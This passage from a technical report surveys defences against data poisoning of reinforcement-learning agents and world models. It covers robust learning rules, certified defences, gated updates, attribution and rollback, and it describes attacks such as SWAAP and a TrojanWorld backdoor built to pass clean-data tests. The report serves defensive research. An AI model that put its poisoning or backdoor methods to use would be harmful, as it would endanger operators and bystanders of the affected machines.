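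In a neural network, the rule clips each record's gradient, which determines how that record changes the weights. This stops a single extreme record from dominating an update. Clipping would probably do less against SWAAP, because its 500 false records have moderate gradients that point in nearly the same direction. This is a guess, since Hu and colleagues tested trimming but not clipping.

### Trimming made SWAAP more damaging

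Hu and colleagues applied a trimming rule called TRIM to humanoid-walk, with 10% of the 5,000 records poisoned and a stealth weight of 0.9. TRIM discarded the 20% of records with the largest residuals, twice as many as the attacker had altered. They also tested TRIM against the simpler attack that copies the harmful model's predictions into the records.

| Attack | Return without TRIM | Return with TRIM | Model-level deviation, without → with |
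|---|---|---|---|
| SWAAP | 521 ± 332 | 183 ± 356 | 0.145 → 0.192 |
| Copied predictions | 727 ± 205 | 599 ± 297 | 0.116 → 0.130 |

The spreads are very wide. A return of 183 ± 356 is about what we would expect if the agent walked normally in one episode out of five and fell over almost immediately in the others. If each figure comes from ten episodes, as in the main experiments on this task, the drop from 521 to 183 is a little over two standard errors. The spread is again across episodes, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary between fine-tuning runs.

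Hu and colleagues conjecture that the false records cause TRIM to discard clean ones. This could happen with the cart. Suppose the old model predicts that the cart moves 1.00 m per command near the loading dock, but it actually moves 0.90 m. SWAAP's stealth penalty encourages changes about as large as the model's own error, here 0.10 m. The attacker raises ten of the twenty dock records from 0.90 to 1.00 m. These false records match the old model's predictions exactly, while the ten true ones have residuals of 0.10 m. Without trimming, a flexible model learns 0.95 m, an error of 0.05 m. If trimming discards the ten true records, the model learns 1.00 m, and the error doubles to 0.10 m.

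A higher poisoned share alone would not explain the result. Even if all 1,000 discarded records were clean, the share would rise only from 10% to 12.5%. Linear interpolation between the untrimmed returns at 10% and 20% gives a return of about 470 at 12.5%. For the conjecture to explain a return of 183, TRIM must have removed the clean records that would have corrected the false ones, as at the dock.

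It's also possible that trimming does harm by itself. The records with the largest residuals may come from moments when the humanoid is losing its balance, and a model that never learns from those moments could fail without any attack. The copied predictions also became more damaging under TRIM, which fits either explanation. Four further tests would help to separate them:

1. Apply TRIM to a clean buffer. If the return stays near 866, trimming is harmless by itself.
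2. Count the false records among the 1,000 discarded. Random discarding would remove about 100, so a much smaller number would support the conjecture.
3. Discard 1,000 random records from the poisoned buffer, to measure the effect of having less data.
4. Repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds.

The result may also depend on which version of TRIM Hu and colleagues tested. They credit the method to a 2012 paper by Biggio, Nelson and Laskov about attacks on support vector machines, a type of classifier. The usual source is *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), which proposed TRIM as a defence for regression. The 2018 method refits the model after each round of trimming and ranks the records by their residuals against the new fit, as in the cart example. Hu and colleagues describe ranking against a reference model, which in their other tests is the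 clean model from before fine-tuning. If that model stays fixed, repeating the procedure never changes the ranking, and TRIM becomes a residual filter that always removes a fifth of the data. The result is therefore weak evidence about the 2018 version, although refitting might not help either if the false records fit the new model well.

### Weighting records by how unfamiliar the situation is

Ye, He, Gu and Zhang (2024), in *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption*, use weights that depend on the state and action but not on the recorded outcome. Their agent learns a model by maximum likelihood, choosing the model under which the recorded transitions are most probable, and uses it to choose a policy. The weighted loss has the form

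$$-\sum_i w_i \log P_\psi(s'_i \mid s_i, a_i)$$

The weight $w_i$ is small if the models that remain plausible differ much more in their predictions of what happens after $(s_i, a_i)$ than in their predictions for the data already collected. One record from such a situation can change the model a great deal, so an attacker would want to put false records there. Suppose the cart gives records from the familiar flat track a weight of 1 and records from a ramp it has hardly used a weight of 0.25. A false record from the ramp then has a quarter of its normal influence on the model, but so does a true one, so the cart needs more trips to learn the ramp.

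Since the weight doesn't depend on the recorded next state, an attacker can't raise it by making that state more believable. A surprising record from a familiar place keeps its full weight, so the cart can still learn that the flat track is wet. Trimming and clipping would reduce the effect of that record.

The *corruption budget* $C$ adds up how far the attacker distorts the transition probabilities over all $T$ episodes. *Regret* is the return the agent loses over those episodes, compared with always following the best policy. Ye and colleagues prove that, apart from logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the problem, the regret of their method is at most

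$$\sqrt{T} + C$$

Suppose, for example, that every episode has a return between 0 and 1, the omitted factors equal one, and fully corrupting an episode uses 1 unit of budget.

| Episodes $T$ | Budget $C$ | Bound on total regret | Average per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 100 (1% of episodes) | 200 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,100 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 (10%) | 101,000 | 0.101 |

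As in Maity and Mitra's bound, more data does not reduce the average loss caused by an attacker who corrupts a constant share of it. Ye and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can avoid an added loss that grows in proportion to $C$. Roughly, an attacker can use the whole budget to make one environment look like another in which a different policy is best, and the agent cannot tell the two apart until the budget runs out.

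The theorem requires a set of candidate models that is not too complex and includes the true dynamics. To compute the exact weights, the agent would have to compare all the plausible models, which is impractical for a network with millions of parameters. An ensemble's disagreement could replace the exact weights, but the guarantee would not necessarily hold. For learning from a fixed buffer of $n$ records, Ye and colleagues also require the data to cover the relevant situations well. The added loss is then of order $C/n$. A buffer with only ten records from the last metre before the dock lacks that coverage.

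### Recovering the truth when most records are corrupt

A learner can sometimes find the exact dynamics even when more than half the records are corrupt. Yalcin, Zhang, Lavaei and Arcak (2023) prove this for linear systems in *Exact Recovery for System Identification with More Corrupt Data than Clean Data*. In the simplest case, a single number $x_t$ describes the state, and

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + d_t$$

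where $d_t$ is zero except when the attacker intervenes. The system has no other noise. The learner minimises the sum of the residuals themselves instead of their squares, so a large residual pulls no harder than a small one.

The cart example shows why this can work. Suppose half the commands are now "move one metre forward" and half are "move one metre back". Out of 100 records, 60 are false, and in each false record the attacker shifts the final position by 20 cm in a random direction. About 30 trips then appear to be 1.20 m long, about 30 appear to be 0.80 m, and the other 40 are exactly 1.00 m. The learner that minimises unsquared residuals picks the median, 1.00 m. The average would typically be off by about 1.5 cm.

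If the attacker shortens all 60 trips instead, the median is 0.80 m. In the equation above, the learner recovers $a$ exactly if

$$\Big|\sum_{t \,\in\, \text{attacked}} \text{sign}(d_t)\,x_t\Big| < \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{clean}} |x_t|$$

The left side is the combined pull of the corrupt records. When most records are corrupt, the inequality can hold only if many of these pulls cancel. Yalcin and colleagues assume that attacks either come at regular intervals or occur with a fixed probability at each time step. With a corrupt majority, random timing is not enough, because an attacker who always pushes in the harmful direction would still succeed. The disturbances must also point in varied directions relative to the state.

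SWAAP is designed to violate this condition, since it uses gradient matching to make the false records shift the model in the same direction. Exact recovery therefore suits faults that are frequent but have no consistent direction, such as a sensor that often returns meaningless values. If the sensor also has ordinary random error, the estimate will be close to the truth but no longer exact.

### A certified floor on the return

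A *certified defence* comes with a proof that covers every attack below a stated size, including attacks not yet invented. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, certify policies that learn from a fixed dataset. They use *differential privacy*, a technique originally designed to stop a trained model from revealing whether a person's data was in its training set. It limits how much any one record can change the distribution of possible models, which also limits what an attacker can gain by controlling that record.

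To train and certify policies that resist a number of altered transitions, the defender proceeds as follows:

1. At each training step, draw a small random sample of records.
2. Clip the gradient so that no record can push the weights beyond a fixed limit.
3. Add random noise to the gradient before updating the weights.
4. Train 50 policies in this way and run each one ten times to estimate the average return.
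5. Calculate how far the average could fall if an attacker had altered up to $r$ records.

Clipping alone would not be enough for this guarantee. A few false records can change the weights early in training, which changes the gradients of all the clean records afterwards. Noise hides these small differences. For any set $S$ of possible policies, training on the clean data $D$ and on the poisoned data $\tilde D$ must satisfy

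$$\Pr[\text{policy from } D \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\text{policy from } \tilde D \in S] + \delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ limits the change and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The same holds with $D$ and $\tilde D$ exchanged. If the return always lies between 0 and $b$, and $J$ is its average after clean training, the average $\tilde J$ after poisoned training satisfies

$$\tilde J \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,(J - b\,\delta)$$

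This is because the probability of achieving any given good return can shrink by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from the small allowance $\delta$. For example, if $\delta$ is negligible and $\varepsilon$ = 0.69, the average return can fall by at most half. In the simplest accounting, $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to the number of altered records, so if each record adds 0.01, the guaranteed return falls to half the clean return at 69 records. Liu and colleagues obtain stronger guarantees with Rényi differential privacy, which tracks more closely how the changes accumulate over many training steps.

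A second certificate covers single decisions in tasks with a limited choice of actions. The 50 policies vote, and the agent takes the most common action. If $\delta$ is negligible, an attack can reduce the winner's share by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ and raise a rival's by the same factor. An action with 80% of the votes against 10% for the next one is therefore safe up to $\varepsilon$ of about 1.04. (The actual calculation also allows for the uncertainty of estimating the shares from only 50 policies.)

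### How much the certificate covers and costs

Liu and colleagues tested two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Each dataset contained two million transitions. The policies came from three standard algorithms, DQN, C51 and IQL, none of which learns a world model. More noise gives a stronger certificate but a lower return in a clean environment. The last column gives the number of trajectories an attacker could alter without changing the agent's action, averaged over the states tested.

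| Task and algorithm | Return without noise | Least noise | Most noise | Trajectories tolerated, least → most noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, DQN | 20.1 | 16.9 | 16.0 | 32.6 → 102.4 |
| Breakout, DQN | 385.4 | 366.6 | 268.4 | 3.2 → 16.9 |
| Breakout, C51 | 389.3 | 369.0 | 102.7 | 3.9 → 21.7 |
| HalfCheetah, IQL | 96.5 | 90.5 | 83.4 | Not applicable |

The cost ranges from about 5% of the return to 74%, even if no attack ever happens.

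The best certificate on Freeway guarantees that total return drops by less than 50% if an attacker alters up to 7.17% of the training trajectories, or about 70 of 976. On Breakout the limit is 2.05%. If the attacker edits individual transitions instead, the Freeway guarantee holds for about ten times as many edits, roughly 700 out of two million transitions, or 0.035%. The 7.17% is therefore not comparable to SWAAP's 10%, which is a share of transitions.

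Liu and colleagues compare their Freeway result with 0.008% for COPA, an earlier certified defence. But 0.008% of 976 trajectories is less than a tenth of one trajectory, so the two percentages probably refer to different datasets or units. The certificates for single decisions are easier to compare. On Freeway with DQN, COPA tolerates an average of 10.1 altered trajectories, and the new method tolerates 58.7 at a similar clean return.

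The tested attacks did less damage than the certificate allows. On HalfCheetah with medium noise, the clean return was 87.0. When the attacker reversed the rewards in 10% of the trajectories, the return fell to 68.5, well above the certified floor of 48.8. At 20%, the return was 61.0 and the floor was 23.2. These attacks changed only the rewards and did not search for the most harmful changes, so a stronger attack might push the return closer to the floor.

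The method could probably be extended to world models. Anything computed from the output of a differentially private procedure keeps the same guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't use the training data again. A planner that used a privately trained world model would therefore also have a certified return. Any reward model or value estimate it used that was trained on the same buffer would also need private training.

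Small fine-tuning buffers are harder to protect. With the same batch size, training would draw each record in a buffer of 5,000 about 400 times as often as each record in a dataset of two million. Each record would then have far more influence, and the defender would need much more noise to hide that influence. A model that learns online also trains repeatedly, so the values of $\varepsilon$ accumulate if an attacker can poison every update. Computing the floor also requires the return of policies trained on clean data, so a defender whose only buffer may already contain false records can't compute it from that buffer.

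### Agents that explore after learning from corrupted data

A learning rule can limit the damage in one part of an agent but leave a problem in another. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, study agents that learn first from stored data and then while acting. The attacker corrupts the original data and the new records as they enter the buffer, but not the agent's actual interaction with the environment. In one attack on the dynamics, the attacker adds random noise to the recorded next states.

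An earlier method, RIQL, protects the agent's value estimates with the Huber loss. With a threshold $\delta$, a residual $x$ contributes

$$\frac{x^2}{2\delta} \;\text{ if } |x| \le \delta, \qquad |x| - \frac{\delta}{2} \;\text{ otherwise}$$

The slope of this loss never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of each record. But He and colleagues found that corrupted data also gives the policy a *heavy tail*, meaning it assigns too much probability to unusual actions. On a simulated hopping task, this tail was heavier with RIQL than with the method RIQL was meant to improve.

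A heavy tail does little harm if the agent always takes its most probable action. During online learning, however, the agent samples other actions in order to explore, and so it tries bad ones more often. To prevent this, He and colleagues keep the original policy frozen and train a second one next to it. Each policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses between them at random, favouring the one with the higher estimated value. An additional term is proportional to

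$$\frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated return after action $a$, $V(s)$ is the estimated return from the state in general, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability with which the policy proposes the action. If an action is both worse than usual and rarely proposed, the term is strongly negative and the agent becomes less likely to take it. He and colleagues clip the term at 100 on the positive side and −10,000 on the negative side, so its main effect is to suppress bad actions.

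The reported improvement is about 13.6% over the same method without this term. The result comes with no certificate, and $Q$ and $V$ are learned from the same corrupted data as the policy. If an attacker had made a bad action look valuable, the correction would not suppress it. None of these agents has a world model, but TD-MPC2 also uses a learned policy and value estimate when it plans. Protecting only its dynamics model could leave the policy and value estimate exposed.

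### Attacks that no learner can overcome

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe an attack that they claim works against any defence. In their setting, the true environment $X$ is one of several possibilities with known probabilities. Before training starts, the attacker replaces $X$ with a training environment $Y$, chosen at random according to probabilities that depend on $X$. The learner knows these probabilities but not which environment is the true one.

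For example, suppose the cart is equally likely to work on a dry track, where each command moves it 1.00 m, or a wet one, where each command moves it 0.80 m. The attacker tosses a coin to choose which kind of track to train it on. The cart can learn to predict its movement on the training track perfectly, but this training gives no information about which track it will work on.

To measure what the learner can find out, Lu and colleagues use the *mutual information* $I(X;Y)$, which is the average reduction in uncertainty about $X$ from observing $Y$. The attacker makes it as small as possible within a budget for replacing environments, a trade-off that engineers study in rate-distortion theory. Let $P_e$ be the probability that the learner's best guess of the true environment is wrong, and let $g$ be the least value the learner can lose by using any policy other than the best one for the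 true environment. Then

$$\text{regret} \ge g\,P_e, \qquad H(P_e) + P_e \log_2 N \ge H(X) - I(X;Y)$$

where $N$ is the number of possible environments and $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. With 16 equally likely environments and no information, $H(X)$ is 4 bits and $H(P_e)$ is at most 1. The learner must therefore guess wrong at least 75% of the time. (The true figure for a blind guess is 94%, so the bound is correct but loose.) The result also assumes that each environment has a different best policy. In an example with three states and two possible environments, the attack cost the learner 44.3% of the value it could otherwise have achieved.

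The claim is mathematically correct, but only because the attacker has so much access. The attacker controls the entire training environment, so the poisoned share is 100% and the learner has no unaltered data from the real environment. Lu and colleagues also describe a version in which the attacker manipulates only what the learner observes, by applying one randomly chosen relabelling of the states to every observation. This is easier to carry out but still affects every record. Neither version needs the random choice, since an attacker who always shows the same training environment reveals just as little.

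This describes an agent that trains only in someone else's simulator better than one that learns where it works. A few trusted observations can defeat the attack. For example, if a reliable sensor with a random error of 5 cm measures one move of the cart, the 20 cm difference between the two tracks will nearly always show which one the cart is on.

An attacker who supplies only a small share of the buffer can force a much smaller error. Suppose one track gives an average of 1.000 m per command and another 0.986 m, again with 5 cm of random error. By adding false records that make up 10% of each batch, an attacker can make the batches from the two tracks statistically identical. Any learning rule must then be wrong by at least 0.7 cm on one of the tracks, however many records it has. Clipping at 5 cm keeps the worst error to about 0.8 cm, so a better rule could improve this one-parameter model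 only slightly. But if the attacker supplies every record from the last metre before the dock, the attacker's share there is 100% again, and only a trusted record from that part of the track can correct the model there.

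## Testing an update before use and undoing it afterwards

A defender with trusted records from the last metre before the dock can train on them or hold them back to test the updated model. The defender then checks the model itself instead of the individual records. False records that pass every filter do no harm if the defender never puts the resulting model in control.

### A gated update

In a *gated update*, new records change only a copy of the model, and the copy has to pass a test before it replaces the current model:

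1. Store the new records apart from the main buffer.
2. Copy the current model and train the copy on the new records. The current model stays in control.
3. Let both models predict the outcomes in the trusted set, and compare their errors.
4. Give both models the same starting states and goals, and compare the plans that come out.
5. Accept the copy if its errors and plans have hardly changed. Reject it if its errors on the trusted set have clearly grown and nothing suggests that the environment has changed. Otherwise hold it and investigate.
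6. After accepting a copy, keep the old model and a list of the records that went into the update.

The trusted set must stay out of the training data, or a copy could do well on it by fitting those records. The defender also needs to know how much errors and plans vary after a harmless update, and can measure this by fine-tuning several copies on records known to be clean. For TD-MPC2, both models should score the same randomly sampled plans. For DreamerV3, the defender also has to train a new actor inside the copy.

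Running the copy in shadow mode, as comma.ai did with its steering-delay estimator, extends the test to real operation, but only to situations that the current model leads to. If the copy would send a delivery robot down the left aisle but the current model always sends it down the right one, shadow mode provides no evidence about the left aisle.

### Equal errors, different plans

Suppose the cart's current model correctly predicts 1.00 m per command, and the trusted records come from the dry track. The cart must again stop as close as possible to the edge of the dock, 9.90 m away, without measuring its position on the way. The table compares four possible copies.

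| New estimate | Cause | Error on trusted records | Commands issued | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.995 m | A few false records | 0.5 cm | 9 | Stops at 9.00 m |
| 1.02 m | False records | 2 cm | 9 | Stops at 9.00 m |
| 0.98 m | False records | 2 cm | 10 | Drives off the edge |
| 0.80 m | The track is wet | 20 cm | 12 | Stops at 9.60 m |

The second and third copies have the same prediction error, but only the third sends the cart over the edge. An average error doesn't show the direction of each mistake or whether it falls near a decision. *TrojanWorld* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about neural world models, where similar prediction errors can change an actor's output or how a planner ranks its candidates.

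Their paper presents an attack, but it contains a formula that a defender could use to compare plans. Let $G(z, u_i)$ be the score that a model gives candidate plan $u_i$ from state $z$, for $M$ shared candidates. Subtracting the average score gives

$$\bar G(z, u_i) = G(z, u_i) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} G(z, u_j)$$

and the squared differences between the two models' values of $\bar G$, averaged over the candidates, measure how much the ranking may have changed. Without the subtraction, a copy that scored every plan five points higher would look very different, although it would choose the same plan. Suppose the current model scores three plans at 10, 8 and 3, and the copy scores them at 9, 10 and 2. The average is 7 in both cases and the measure is only 2, but the best plan has changed. A defender should therefore also count how often the chosen action changes, and check how badly the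 new choice would do according to the current model.

### A changed plan can be a better plan

The wet track is the difficult case for this test. The fourth copy has by far the largest error on the trusted records and its plan differs most from the current one, but it is the only copy that has learned something true. The current model would issue nine commands on the wet track and stop at 7.20 m. If an attacker had produced the same copy on a dry track, the errors and plans in the test would be identical, and the cart would drive off the edge.

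A plan comparison therefore detects updates that change the agent's plans, whether for better or worse. An agent learns online to improve its plans, so a gate that rejected every update that changed them would also reject the improvements. The defender needs evidence from outside the two models to choose between them.

One way to get it is to run a trial on an open stretch of track under trusted observation. After one command, the models predict 1.00 m and 0.98 m, a 2 cm difference that is hard to detect with a 5 cm sensor error. After ten commands they differ by 20 cm, and one measurement will usually show which is right. Compounding errors, which are dangerous in operation, therefore make the models easier to tell apart in a trial. If the trial confirms that the track is wet, the defender should add the new measurements to the trusted set, because without them the gate will flag every later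 update that is correct for wet conditions.

### Rejecting data for the harm it does

Judging data by its effect on the trained model goes back at least to Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. They attacked SpamBayes, an email filter that learns from the messages it receives. The attacker sends spam containing an English dictionary of 98,568 words. A filter trained on these messages associates ordinary words with spam and blocks legitimate mail. In a training set of 10,000 messages, about 100 attack messages were enough to make the filter useless to most people.

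The defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures how training on each message changes the filter's performance and leaves out messages that make it much worse. Nelson and colleagues report that this greatly reduced the effect of the dictionary attack. Their tests used training sets of only 20 messages and test sets of 50, so a single message full of dictionary words stood out.

SWAAP's records would be much harder to catch one at a time. In a batch of 100 cart records, one false displacement of 0.80 m shifts the estimate by 0.2 cm, while a sensor error of 5 cm makes the estimate vary by about 0.5 cm. Testing each of 5,000 records separately would also take 5,000 rounds of fine-tuning. A defender could instead test groups of records, such as all those from one trip. If the cart's ten false records came from a single trip of ten commands, leaving out that trip would move the estimate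 from 0.98 m back to 1.00 m. But if each of ten trips contained one false record, the estimate would stay at 0.98 m whichever trip was left out.

Nelson and colleagues also describe an attack that targets one email, such as a competitor's bid. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in that bid. A test set without similar messages might show no harm. A trusted set of driving records would have the same weakness if it contained nothing from the location the attacker targets.

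### What monitoring found after SWAAP

The model-level deviations reported by Hu and colleagues show how much the poisoned models' predictions had changed. Their figures do not show how a gate would have performed, because they measured the models only in operation. The table gives six of their twelve tasks, ordered by relative rise. The random target is the meaningless model they used for comparison.

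| Task | Deviation before the update | After random target | After SWAAP | Rise under SWAAP | Return lost under SWAAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog-run | 0.052 | 0.054 | 0.064 | 23% | 25% |
| Humanoid-run | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.063 | 29% | 12% |
| Pen-twirl-hard | 0.057 | 0.079 | 0.101 | 77% | 22% |
| Push | 0.080 | 0.176 | 0.171 | 114% | 8% |
| Pick-cube | 0.028 | 0.029 | 0.069 | 146% | 9% |
| Lift-cube | 0.019 | 0.071 | 0.068 | 258% | 9% |

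The deviation rose on every task, but the size of the rise was a poor indicator of the damage. Dog-run had the smallest rise and the largest loss, while push had more than twice its normal deviation and lost only 8%. A fixed limit for all tasks would also fail, because a healthy model on push has a deviation of 0.080, almost the same as the 0.081 of the harmful dog-run model that more than halved the return when installed directly.

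The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the "before" figures describe the model before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself could have caused part of the rise. This is unlikely to matter much on dog-run, where the random target hardly raised the deviation. On lift-cube, the random target raised it as much as SWAAP did, and only a clean fine-tune could show how much of a rise is normal. Second, each model was measured on the states its own agent reached. An agent that plans badly may end up in unfamiliar states where even a good model predicts poorly, so the same models might differ less on a fixed trusted set.

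Hu and colleagues call this kind of monitoring a late defence because the agent may already have behaved harmfully before anyone diagnoses the model. In a fleet with pooled learning, every machine may have received the same model by then. An operator can limit this risk by giving an accepted copy to a few machines first and keeping them away from edges, people and high speeds until enough real outcomes are available.

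### The direction of an update

A defender can also look at how the weights changed. A *task vector* is the difference between a model's weights after and before it learns a task, $\psi_{\text{after}} - \psi_{\text{before}}$. *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these vectors to detect poisoned tasks. The learner in the paper takes one task after another and keeps no old examples. The attacker sees only the current task, knows nothing about the model, and uses ordinary image corruptions. Poisoning one task still harmed both the learner's memory of earlier tasks and its ability to learn new ones.

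The experiments were on image classification, and results may differ for a world model, where successive updates come from the same machine instead of separate tasks. Legitimate updates can also be unusual. For the cart, the vector is a single number, which is −0.02 m after the attack and −0.20 m when the track gets wet. A detector that looked for large changes would stop the wet-track update instead of the attack. The direction of a change in millions of weights contains more information than a single number, but SWAAP's attacker also aims for a harmful model close to the original, which should keep the change small.

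### Tracing harm to particular records

When a model fails a test or misbehaves in use, the defender wants to know which records are responsible. *Data attribution* estimates how much each training record contributed to some result. One common method, TracIn, follows the training steps. Let $f(\psi)$ be the quantity of interest, here the model's error on the trusted set, and $\ell_i(\psi)$ the training loss on record $i$. The score of the record is

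$$I_i = \sum_{j} \eta_j\, \nabla f(\psi_j) \cdot \nabla \ell_i(\psi_j)$$

where the sum covers the training steps $j$ that used the record, and $\eta_j$ is the step size. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that fits the record also reduces the trusted error, and the score is positive. A negative score means that fitting the record made the trusted error worse.

For the cart with an estimate of 0.98 m, the gradient of the squared trusted error is −0.04. The gradient of the loss is 0.36 for a false record of 0.80 m and −0.04 for a true one. Multiplying the two gradients, and leaving out the step size, gives each false record a score of −0.0144 and each true record +0.0016, so the scores distinguish the ten false records from the true ones. At the old estimate of 1.00 m, however, the trusted error and its gradient are both zero, so every record scores zero. The defender therefore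 has to compute the scores after the false records have started to move the model.

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from SWAAP's, adapts TracIn to agents that learn online with PPO. In each round of PPO, the agent collects a new buffer of experience with its current policy and then updates the policy. The researchers scored each record by its effect on an estimate of the return, removed the records with negative scores, and trained again from the policy saved at the start of the round. This consistently improved the return in the environments they report, with three random seeds each.

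They also made the procedure a regular part of training, using a score that takes less compute and is calculated only at the start of each round. Across six tasks, including simulated driving and walking, the agents needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Removing a similar share of records at random made the agents worse than ordinary training, so the benefit did not come from using less data. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them, because the combined effect of the records is not the sum of their individual effects.

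The harmful records in these experiments were genuine, and typically the agent had overestimated or underestimated how good an action was. Hu, Wu and colleagues used the training buffer as the standard for a good result, which is risky if an attacker has written part of it. A defender would need to use the trusted set instead. None of the agents learned a world model, though the formula applies to any model trained by gradient steps.

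The scores cover a single round, but a false record can affect later ones. Suppose a delivery robot learns from a false record that the left aisle is blocked, and goes right for a month. One could ask how the model would look if the defender deleted that record and kept the month's other data, or if the record had never existed. In the second case, the robot would have used the left aisle and collected different data. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) points out that two such questions have the same answer for a fixed dataset, but different answers when the learner influences its future data. *RL-IF* (2026) proposes a measure of what leaving out one piece of experience would do across several rounds.

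### Restoring, retraining and unlearning

The quickest repair is to restore a model saved before the attack. The defender also has to restore the policy, the value estimate and any reference model that learned from the same records, or the restored model will work with damaged parts. If nobody knows when the attack began, the defender can test the saved versions on the trusted set. With 64 versions, a binary search finds the first bad one in about six tests, if every later version is also bad and the trusted set reveals the fault.

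Restoring an old model also removes everything true that the agent has learned since. A car that has adapted to worn tyres would go back to predicting as if they were new. The defender can recover most of this knowledge by retraining the old model on the later records, excluding the suspect ones. A signed log of the records used in each update helps with this.

The result depends on which records the defender removes. Removing the cart's ten false records returns the estimate to 1.00 m, but removing ten true ones by mistake lowers it from 0.980 to 0.978 m. The remaining records may also be accurate but one-sided. After a month of using the right aisle, the robot's log has no recent evidence about the left aisle, so someone has to send the robot there before the retrained model can be trusted on that route.

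*Unlearning* tries to remove the effect of particular records without retraining. For the cart, this is simple arithmetic. The old average of 100 records was 0.98 m, and ten of them were 0.80 m, so the average of the others is

$$\frac{100 \times 0.98 - 10 \times 0.80}{90} = 1.00 \text{ m}$$

No equally simple formula exists for undoing a false record's effect on a neural network, because an early false record also affects what the network learns from later ones. Taking a gradient step in the opposite direction only approximately undoes the direct effect, and it leaves the one-sided data in place. For a small buffer of 5,000 records, retraining from a saved model is probably safer.

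### Recovering from a manipulated environment

Deleting records does not help much if an attacker manipulated the whole training environment, since there may be no good records left to train on. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) studies attackers who change physical properties such as friction during training, so the records are staged, in this report's terms. The agent then has to recover in a normal environment, which it does in three stages.

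During *preparation*, a server learns a dynamics model $\theta_S$ from several agents whose environments have the same structure but different properties. Each agent $i$ starts from the server's model, adjusts it with one gradient step on some of its own records, and measures the error on others. The server looks for the starting point that works best after this adjustment:

$$\min_{\theta_S} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} L_i^{\text{test}}\big(\theta_S - \alpha \nabla L_i^{\text{train}}(\theta_S)\big)$$

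Here $K$ is the number of agents, $L_i$ is the prediction error on agent $i$'s records, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The model is meant to adapt quickly, even if it is not accurate for any one environment. During *diagnosis*, the poisoned agent downloads this model and fine-tunes it on a few records from the real environment. During *recovery*, the agent plans with the adapted model or uses imagined experience to repair its policy.

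In a small grid world with hills, ten agents took part in the preparation. A poisoned agent recovered after only two episodes in the real environment, while an agent without the shared model did not. The method worked slightly less well when the attacker had manipulated all ten training environments, but a simpler server that only averaged the agents' model updates failed completely.

A second task, balancing a pole on a cart, shows that a repair can do harm. The attacker fixed the pole length at 0.5 during training, and the researchers then tested lengths from 0.1 to 0.9. With the shared model, the agents recovered well at all lengths. An agent that planned with its own repaired model, without help from the server, also improved somewhat. But an agent that used its own repaired model to retrain its policy did worse than one that attempted no repair. Xu and colleagues attribute this to errors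 in the local model, which affected policy training more than planning.

The method assumes that the server is secure and that the records collected during diagnosis are true. Because the recovery uses only two episodes of data, an attacker who can still alter the log could spoil it with very few false records, so the agent should collect those episodes under trusted observation.

### A backdoor that clean tests miss

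TrojanWorld shows that a test can miss a backdoor if the trusted set doesn't include its trigger. The attacker is a supplier who trains a world model and distributes it to others. The supplier plants the backdoor by controlling the training data and objective, not through the experience stream. When a magenta sphere is in the camera's view, the backdoor is meant to make the agent take an action the attacker chose.

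The supplier starts from a clean model and changes only the world model, not the actor or planner. One part of the training objective makes the target action look best when the sphere is present, a second makes that preference last after the sphere has gone, and a third keeps behaviour normal when the sphere has never appeared. For a planner, the third part minimises the difference from the clean model in the plan-score comparison given above, so the supplier trains the model to pass a plan comparison on ordinary scenes.

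Huang and colleagues tested TD-MPC2, DreamerV3 and r2Dreamer in simulation. Without the trigger, the backdoored agents kept at least 98.8% of the clean agents' performance, averaged over two tasks in each benchmark. The researchers also tried three repairs on DreamerV3, in a task where a simulated finger spins an object. *Fine-Pruning* removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the rest. *SHINE* looks for features that explain the agent's decisions, then retrains the agent to depend less on suspicious ones. *Neural Cleanse* tries to reconstruct the trigger, here to filter it from the input. Each repair used trusted data without the trigger sphere.

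| Repair | Return without trigger | Return lost with trigger | Distance from target action, sphere visible | Distance after sphere removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 654 | 50% | 0.018 | 0.008 |
| Fine-Pruning, 5% | 646 | 31% | 0.025 | 0.395 |
| Fine-Pruning, 15% | 614 | 28% | 0.026 | 0.534 |
| SHINE | 438 | 54% | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| Neural Cleanse | 653 | 50% | 0.019 | 0.007 |

A clean agent on this task had a return of 679 and stayed about 0.92 away from the target action. Fine-Pruning made the attack wear off sooner after the sphere disappeared, but the agent still took almost exactly the target action while the sphere was visible. SHINE lowered the normal return by a third and left the backdoor intact. Neural Cleanse changed almost nothing. These results cover only one task, with ten episodes per condition. The attack's designers also adapted the repairs from other kinds of system,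 so specialists might get better results.

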